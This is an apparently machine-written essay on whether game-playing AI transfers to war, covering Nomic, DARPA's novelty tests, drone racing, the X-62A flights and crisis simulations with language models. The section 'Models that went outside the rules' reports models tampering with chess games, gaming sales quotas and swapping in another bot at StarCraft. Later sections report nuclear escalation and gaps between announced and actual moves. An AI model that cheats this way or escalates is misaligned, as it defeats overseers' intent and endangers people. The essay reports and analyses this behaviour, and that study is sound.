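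GPT-6 Astra did much the same when ARC Prize let it run code. In a maze game, it wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle fights and predict the patrols. These programs are as narrow as any chess engine, but a general agent wrote them during the game. If this works in conflict, an opponent who changes the situation could face a new specialized program within hours. So far, the evidence comes from games whose rules stay the same long enough for the agent to learn them.

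### Broad skills and short aims

These agents play a much wider range of games than AlphaGo, but their goals still end with the task:

| Agent | Where the goal comes from | How long the agent pursues it | What it keeps for the next task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Training | One game | Nothing |
| XLand agent | A task generator | Two minutes | Nothing |
| AdA | A task generator | Several attempts at one task | Nothing |
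| SIMA 2 | Instructions from a person or another model | Until it finishes or runs out of time | A short memory of recent play |
| Language models on ARC-AGI-3 | Clues in the game | One game | Nothing |

The table covers what an agent keeps while its weights are fixed. Further training can carry skills from one task to another, as it did when SIMA 2 practised in ASKA.

A system with very narrow skills can also act to do better in later rounds, as some of Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma agents did. Developers can therefore broaden a system's skills without making its aims more persistent, or the reverse.

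An agent can remember things from one task to the next without having a persistent goal. The agents in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) save confirmed rules, failed guesses and useful scripts in files, which they can consult when the game becomes too long for the model to take in at once. A developer could easily keep those files for the next game. The agent's memory would then outlast the task, but the agent could still use it only to win the current game.

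Breadth still affects how much harm a persistent goal could do. AlphaGo Zero is harmless because it has no knowledge of computers and can't run code. The safety of a language model without those limits depends much more on what it is trying to do and for how long. ARC Prize checked whether GPT-6 Astra had tried to break out of the restricted environment where it ran its code, and found no evidence that it had.

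## What changes when the rules themselves can be contested?

The ARC-AGI-3 games hide their rules from the player, but nobody can change those rules during play. In a real conflict, the rules are contestable, meaning that the parties can change, break or dispute them. They can invent tactics, break agreements, bring in allies or disagree about who has won. The computer scientist Epstein wrote in 1999 that playing to win is a well-defined problem "given unambiguous rules", and the methods behind AlphaGo and its successors rely on such rules in several ways.

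### What a game fixes

| What a game fixes | What depends on it | What an enemy might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | AlphaGo's policy network and regret matching, which both choose from a known list of actions | Use a weapon or tactic that nobody has listed |
| The victory condition | The reward for winning, which trains the policy and value networks | Give up the town and try to turn public opinion against the war |
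| The players | The minimax theorem's guarantee, which covers two players with opposed interests | Bring in an ally or break up the other side's coalition |
| The end | The return formula, which adds up rewards until the last step | Keep fighting after the surrender |
| The reset | Self-play, which needs millions of fresh starts | Exploit losses that carry over to the next battle |
| A simulator | AlphaZero's search and the training of Ataraxos | Do something the simulator leaves out |

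Researchers have relaxed some of these requirements one at a time. MuZero searches without being given the rules, and Cicero plays against six people at once. But MuZero still needs many games under the same rules, and the number of players in Cicero's game is fixed at seven. In a war, all the requirements in the table can fail at once.

### Small worlds and large worlds

In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage described an ideal way to make decisions. A person lists the states the world might be in and the available actions, then chooses the action $a$ with the largest value of

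$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is how good the result of action $a$ would be in that state. Savage thought this worked only in a small world, where the person can list all the possibilities in advance. In a large world, some possibilities are missing from the list.

Two-player poker is a small world because a program can list every pair of hidden cards the opponent might hold and give each one a probability. Go is also a small world in principle, since its rules determine every position that can arise. Savage thought even chess was too complicated for anyone to plan completely this way. Search avoids this problem by examining a tiny sample of the possible positions, and the rules ensure that all the others are legal too.

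A missing possibility causes more trouble than an unlikely one. After some evidence $e$, the probability of a state becomes

$$p(s\mid e)=\frac{p(e\mid s)\,p(s)}{p(e)}$$

Strong evidence can quickly make a state likely even if $p(s)$ starts at one in a million, but if $p(s)$ starts at zero because nobody thought of the state, no evidence can raise it. AlphaGo had assigned a low probability to Lee Sedol's move 78, but the move was legal, so the program could start analysing the new position as soon as he played it. A commander whose enemy does something truly new has to add it to the list of possible states before analysing it.

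### A game about changing the rules

In *Nomic*, a game the philosopher Peter Suber invented in 1982, changing the rules is a move. The game starts with 29 rules, and players propose changes and vote on them. Sixteen are called "immutable", but players can make one mutable by a unanimous vote and then amend it like any other. At first, players earn points mostly by throwing a die. Suber kept scoring simple so that players could decide what kind of game they wanted.

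Players can even amend the rule that they must obey the rules. A German philosopher wrote to Suber that they should not be able to change this rule. Suber thought the philosopher had missed the point, and that players who repealed it would "deserve what they get".

Suppose a player needs ten more points to win, and the others vote to double the target. A program trained on the old target now has the wrong estimate of how good each position is. It would have done better to trade favours for votes. Players can also win without reaching the target, by getting the others to pass a rule that looks harmless but creates a paradox.

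AlphaGo's search needs a procedure that lists the legal moves. In Nomic it can be very hard to tell whether a move is legal, so the game provides for a judge. Suber warns that even when a program only keeps the records, its programmers can end up making decisions that belong to the players, because they have to settle details that the wording of a rule leaves open. Anyone building a simulator of a real conflict likewise has to decide what counts as breaking a ceasefire, for example, and a system trained in the simulator learns that definition.

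A player who only wants to win one game of Nomic still has reason to change its rules, so contestable rules don't require a goal that outlasts the game. But they can make it unclear when the game is over. Suber notes that players may vote to extend the game to times when they think they have stopped playing. A system told to win "this game" would then have a task with no definite end, although its developers meant the task to be bounded.

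War is less orderly than the game Nomic, because one side in a war can break a rule without asking anyone, while Nomic players change the rules by following the existing ones.

### The case that war is not a game

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides decisions into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, and judgement determines what each outcome is worth. In Savage's formula, prediction provides $p$ and judgement provides $u$. Goldfarb and Lindsay count beating Go champions as a success of prediction. AlphaGo needed no judgement in their sense because the rules of Go already define a win.

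Suppose a commander values a town at 100 points. A direct attack has an 80 per cent chance of taking it, and a siege has a 60 per cent chance. If the siege harms no civilians, the attack is the better choice only if the harm it does to them counts for less than 20 points. The enemy may not be able to change the 80 per cent, but it can move its headquarters next to a hospital. That makes the commander's decision much harder, even though the prediction is still accurate.

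Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI gets good at solving a problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". The adversary might pursue an unexpected aim, feed false data to its opponent's systems or try to split its opponent's alliance. They therefore think that AI will make human judgement more important in war, and that wars could become longer and less decisive. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they add that much of commercial AI's value comes from good data and clear judgement, which armies may not have in wartime.

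Hunter and Bowen (2023) go further in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*. They argue that command depends on abduction, or finding the best explanation for something puzzling, whereas machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from past cases. Suppose an enemy unit that has used its radios every night goes silent. By induction, a commander would expect it to be back on the air tomorrow. By abduction, the commander might guess that it has moved, or wants to look as if it has, even if nothing quite like this has happened before. Hunter and Bowen think that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction. They agree with two other writers that "AlphaGo ain't warfare, and it ain't strategy", but find those writers not pessimistic enough because they still seem to credit AI with some tactical sense.

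This claim was easier to defend in 2023. GPT-6 Astra can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game while playing it, which looks a lot like abduction. Those games are simple and contain no enemy planting false clues, so success at them doesn't show that a model could command an army. But it makes it hard to believe that machine learning can't do this kind of reasoning.

Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest hurdle to using AI in war. A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every case of it. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to represent any computation, so no program can always work out who will win. This is a weak objection, because people can't solve every case either, and a program can win most of its games without doing so.

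Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument holds up better because it doesn't depend on what machines are bad at. A system with perfect predictions would still need a judgment of how much the town was worth. Their argument also doesn't support the idea that the machine needs lasting aims of its own, because they leave the aims to people.

### Bounded contests within a war

Many of the contests within a war are similar to games, though the war itself may not be one. A missile defence system, for example, has a few minutes, a limited number of interceptors and a clear measure of success. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of military uses of the method, describes tactical decisions as smaller in scope and impact than strategic ones, with shorter time horizons. According to *Game Theory in Defence Applications*, the payoffs in military models usually come from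 the value of targets and resources and the priority of objectives. Once someone has chosen those payoffs, programs like those that play Go or poker may be useful.

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept part of this. They expect full automation where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. Where goals are clear but data are poor, they think automation is dangerous, because a weapon might fire on civilians or friendly troops. They would have people and machines share intelligence work and planning, but would leave strategy and command to people.

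Dividing a war into bounded contests answers the claim that AlphaGo's methods have no use in war. It answers the objection from conflict less well, because the enemy can choose a different contest. If missile defence works well, the enemy may sabotage the factory that makes the interceptors. The defence program could then stop every missile while its side loses the war. Someone has to notice the change and set new tasks. People can do this if the enemy takes months to change its approach, but if it takes only hours, the pressure grows to give the job to a system that runs continuously, like the overseer Ngo described.

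### Monopoly with changing rules

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tested AI programs on games whose rules change partway through, including Monopoly in its SAIL-ON programme. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) explains how a small change can ruin a trained program. If half the properties suddenly cost five to ten times as much, a program that learned to buy at the old prices will soon go bankrupt.

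Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe the test platform in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. They kept the simulator separate from player development so that it could introduce changes the players' developers had not anticipated.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI player that played 100 games against three simple bots in each trial. The evaluators changed something during one of the games and kept the change for the rest of the trial. The team that built the player didn't know what the changes would be, so they couldn't train a large network in advance the way AlphaGo's developers had.

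Their agent looks one move ahead and scores the result with a formula that uses the current rents, prices and dice. Suppose each of three opponents has a 10 per cent chance of landing on a property with a $50 rent. The expected rent is 3 × 0.1 × 50, or $15. If the evaluators double the rent, the agent puts the new figure into the formula and gets $30, without retraining. If they change the dice, it estimates the new odds from the rolls it observes. It also keeps some cash in reserve for bad luck.

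The agent won 76 per cent of its games before any change. Afterwards, it won:

| Kind of change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of property or action | 71% | 65% | 29% |
| Different values, such as rents | 70% | 94% | 62% |
| Rearranged board or colour sets | 75% | 78% | 82% |

Four equally good players would each win 25 per cent of games, so at 29 per cent the agent had lost almost all of its advantage. The best competing agent won 43 per cent under the same changes. The 94 per cent win rate does not necessarily show good adaptation. The best competitor's win rate also rose, from 64 to 69 per cent, so the change may have hurt the three bots more.

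Detecting a change and playing well after it were separate skills. The agent detected the hard rearrangements in only 32 per cent of trials but won 82 per cent of its games after them, probably because its formula used the new layout anyway. It detected the hard new kinds of property or action more often, in 48 per cent of trials, but did far worse after them. It is much easier to fit a new number into a formula than a new kind of thing, which is roughly Savage's distinction between small and large worlds.

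An enemy would be harder to deal with than these evaluators, who made one change per trial and left the aim of the game the same. An enemy would look for the most damaging change, then make another once the agent recovered.

### Models that went outside the rules

General-purpose models have sometimes broken a game's rules. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, had reasoning models play chess against Stockfish, a much stronger player. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37 per cent of matches and succeeded 6 per cent of the time, according to Slashdot's *When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats, Study Finds*. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11 per cent, without prompting. The researchers thought the cause was reinforcement learning that rewards models for solving hard problems.

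Other evidence supports this explanation. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out that the chess study covered only one artificial setting, so they tested models in eight. In one, it is the last day of the quarter and the model can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested exploited such loopholes at least sometimes in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the training raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 per cent.

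Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that models often take "the path of least resistance" despite the rules they are given. The sales test shows that a model can do this without a long-term goal, since its target lasts only until the end of the day.

A public example came in October 2026, at a StarCraft tournament for bots written by language models. The tournament was part of the same StarSkirmish project in which GPT-6 Astra later led the other models but rarely beat the best human-written bots. On 2 October, the model downloaded Stardust, a leading human-written bot created by Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen in 2020, and ran it in place of its own bot, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026). The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored the model's earlier code and let it continue.

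Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) reports that the model then beat other high-level bots, leaving only Pluto, a human-written bot, unbeaten. Two days later, McPheeters asked online whether the model could avoid losing 1,000 games to nil, presumably against Pluto, and answered no, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026).

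IBTimes UK describes a debate about whether the model had cheated or just solved the problem in an unexpected way. Programmers often reuse each other's code, but this tournament was supposed to compare bots that the models had written, so running Stardust defeated the purpose. McPheeters had to act as a judge, as someone does in Nomic when the rules don't settle a question. Later that month, McPheeters ran the benchmark without internet access.

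### Bounded goals and unbounded means

A system with more options has a better chance of winning if it knows when to use them, as in Gwern's argument for agents. Having more options helps against an enemy that breaks the rules, but the chance of winning doesn't account for an action's other effects.

For example, suppose an army tells a system to keep a supply road open until Friday. These figures are invented:

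| Plan | Chance of keeping the road open | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol the road | 70% | Few |
| Jam the enemy's radios | 80% | Some nearby civilians lose their signal |
| Jam every radio in the region | 90% | Ambulances can't reach hospitals by radio |

If the system considers only the chance of success, it will jam every radio. The deadline doesn't prevent this, because the plan works before Friday. Limiting the system to patrols would prevent it, but would also help an enemy that used radios to coordinate ambushes.

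To think of jamming, the system needs to know what radios do and to control a jammer, but it doesn't need a persistent goal. In this example, the wider choice of actions creates both the advantage over a rule-breaking enemy and the danger to bystanders.

Drexler's definition of a service limits resources as well as time, so a system that takes over equipment it was not assigned is no longer a service. That limit is easy to enforce in Go, but in a large world nobody can list in advance everything the system must leave alone. General instructions help, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that even telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of its task reduced the exploitation without eliminating it. Cutting off access, as McPheeters did, is more reliable, but a system that has to defend a road or a computer network can't be cut off from it.

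Nomic's two kinds of rule suggest a compromise. An army could let a system change its tactics freely but require a commander's approval for any new kind of action, such as jamming civilian radios. This would work best when new situations are rare or the commander can answer quickly. An enemy would try to create new situations often and delay the commander's answers, so the army would have to decide in advance whether the system should then wait or act.

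## What have trials of AI in conflict outside games found?

No public trial has put an AI system in charge of a war. The closest evidence comes from drone races, practice air combat and simulated crises. Drone races are nearly games. In real crises, the parties can dispute aims and agreements, but the simulations have fixed most of these in advance.

### Drone racing

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a program that raced a small drone against three human champions. Each race was three laps through seven square gates, and the pilots had a week to practise on the track. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second.

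Swift learned in simulation, where it got rewards for moving towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view of its camera. Because the simulator didn't match the real drone exactly, the team recorded some flights on the track, measured the differences and trained Swift further in a corrected simulator. Its vision system still depended on the surroundings looking as they had in training.

Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time, so it couldn't slow down to avoid crashing when it was far ahead, as a human pilot can. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the other drone, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. A program that could detect its opponent might learn to avoid some of these losses without having any aim beyond the race.

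A later drone relied less on special equipment. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* on an April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi, where the organisers chose the hall and allowed no external tracking system. Their single-camera drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. None of the three recorded a finishing time against it, but the drone didn't record one in the final either, so that win is little evidence of its speed.

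The team had trained several networks, some faster and some more reliable. It flew one in the quarter-final and a faster one after that, so people chose how much risk to take. The drone came only third in a separate race between four drones because it had no way to avoid collisions. *On Your Own* (2025) describes another drone that beat professionals in an arena with tracking equipment and was competitive with a champion in an arena without it.

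### Air combat

In August 2020, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event, reported that Heron Systems' winning program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", 5–0.

The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Heron's program flew straight at the enemy while firing its gun, then turned away at the last moment, and that Banger, who had watched the earlier rounds, tried to evade these attacks but never fired a shot.

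Air force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because the aircraft could collide. In the simulation, the program lost only a round if it collided. It also had perfect information, which is unavailable in real combat, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). The result is good evidence that a bounded program can out-fly a person under those conditions, but weaker evidence about a real fight.

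DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to real aircraft with the X-62A, a modified F-16. Safety pilots aboard could take over, and the programs had to follow flight-safety rules. DARPA (2026) says these flights proved an AI agent could fly a fighter in a dogfight, which is a weaker claim than saying it would usually win. In May 2024, an AI-controlled F-16 carrying Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour, as Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

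In tests announced in August 2026, AI agents used an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). The X-62 VISTA followed the AI's commands within limits its users had set (Bennet, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*). Such limits can rule out a tactic like Heron's even if it would win.

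Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026) describes close-range mock dogfights as routine for AI. The next step is combat beyond visual range, where each side depends much more on its sensors and has more chances to deceive the other.

### Language models in simulated crises

Strategy is further from a fixed game, and here the evidence comes mainly from language models playing national leaders. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had copies of one model run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. The nations chose from 27 actions, and the researchers gave each action a score of

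$$2^x-4$$

where $x$ runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear strike. A nation that took one calming action (−2) and one violent but non-nuclear action (28) would score 26.

All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally did. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, used them in about 7 per cent of its actions. These models are now obsolete. The researchers had also told some nations to try to change the world order, so even the "neutral" scenario included a source of conflict.

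In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side won the game if its lead became large enough.

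At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets, in 95 per cent of games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the simulation's accident rule escalated it. Under this rule, every nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a blog post about the study, objects that these accidents could only escalate, and counts 46 of them.

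#### What deadlines did

Payne's games also suggest that a time limit can make a system more dangerous. Nine games could run for 40 turns, while the other twelve had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, when the side with more territory won. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight that had one. It rarely used nuclear weapons when there was no deadline, but used them in every game with a deadline.

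A player who is losing on the last turn has good reason to gamble. Suppose a win is worth 1, an ordinary loss 0 and a catastrophe $-c$. If the gamble wins with probability $p$ and otherwise causes a catastrophe, it is better than accepting defeat when

$$p-(1-p)c>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c<\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With a 30 per cent chance of winning, $c$ would have to be below 0.43. In a real nuclear war, $c$ would be vastly higher, but a nuclear victory counts the same as any other in Payne's win rates. A deadline gives a system less reason to prepare for the future, but it can also remove a reason for restraint. Developers who rely on time limits for safety therefore also need to account for the effects that remain after the system's task ends.

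We can't be sure that the deadlines caused the change because, as Payne acknowledges, they came with different scenarios. In one of these, the models were given the statement "Success requires decisive nuclear action", and Gemini chose all-out war.

#### Deception and realism

Claude's announcements matched its actions 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation. At higher levels, it usually did more than it had announced. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust and then exploiting it. If that is right, Claude's behaviour resembled Diplodocus's betrayal in Diplomacy, which also needed no aim beyond the current game.

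The evidence for deception is weaker than it first appears. According to Payne's appendix, each side saw the other's announcement only on the next turn, together with the action the other had taken, although another passage implies otherwise. A false announcement could therefore affect a model's reputation but not mislead its opponent about the current turn. In Payne's most dramatic example, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action, but an accident turned it into all-out war. GPT-5.2's earlier restraint had misled its opponent, but we don't know that it had planned this.

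Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that these games provide evidence about language models, not human leaders. But an army that wants advice from a language model needs to know how the model behaves. Panda and Reddie also point out that published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, so models have had fewer examples of compromise to learn from.

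That behaviour depends heavily on the prompt's wording. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, and a legal framing strongly reduced escalation. The effect of wording varies between models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), adding phrases about existential stakes and a high payload raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats or use from 16 to 24 per cent. Claude's rose from 9.6 to 10.7 per cent, which could be chance.

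Presenting a decision as a game may also make models less cautious. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game.

Language models may also be unrealistic opponents. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a NATO Arctic wargame with an AI adversary, warns that such systems can behave too rationally and underrepresent leaders' psychology and political instability.

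### The terms of each trial

| Trial | Who set the objective | When it ended | What the opponent could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift's races | The researchers | After three laps, or when both drones had crashed | How it flew |
| AlphaDogfight | DARPA | After five simulated fights | How it flew |
| X-62A intercepts | The test team | At the end of each test | At most, how it flew |
| Rivera's simulations | The researchers, through descriptions of each nation | After 14 turns | Its messages and its choice of listed actions |
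| Payne's games | Payne, through the scenarios | At a decisive lead, a deadline or turn 40 | Its announcements and its choice of listed actions |

None of these opponents could bring in an ally from outside the simulation or reject the definition of winning. The trials therefore leave out most of the ways opponents can contest the rules in a real conflict.

The wins over people came from bounded programs for racing and air combat. The language models are much more general, but each pursued an assigned objective until the game ended. They also played against other language models, so their results don't show that they could outwit a human government. No trial included an open-ended agent, so the trials don't show whether one would have done better.

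### Who gives the orders

The US military's public tests mostly keep a similar division between people and machines. In July 2026, DARPA described flights of converted F-16s as "human-on-the-loop", meaning that a person supervises the AI and can step in. Human pilots may eventually direct uncrewed aircraft that fly missions alongside crewed ones. By September, Anduril's uncrewed Fury had flown beside F-35 fighters, but the company was still working towards demonstrating real teamwork (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*).

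This division is harder to maintain when the AI helps with command. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) says developers are already building, testing or selling language-model agents that combine battlefield information and help manage operations. Such an agent turns a commander's intent into a list of tasks and keeps gathering information until it reaches the goal. If the order is to secure a valley, the agent may decide which reports matter and which threats to list first. The commander still chooses, but from options that depend on how the agent interpreted the order. The paper's argument is based on how the agents work and doesn't show how well they perform against an enemy.

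After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Bessent added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). This leaves room for automation in smaller actions. "Involved" could also describe either an officer who approves every strike or one who approves a whole campaign and lets a machine pick the targets. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

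The public evidence so far fits Drexler's model, in which machines carry out bounded tasks and people choose the aims. But that evidence is limited. The number of successful intercepts, for example, doesn't measure how well the X-62A would do against a pilot who could jam its sensors, send decoys or call in a second aircraft. Armed forces also have good reasons to keep their most informative results secret.
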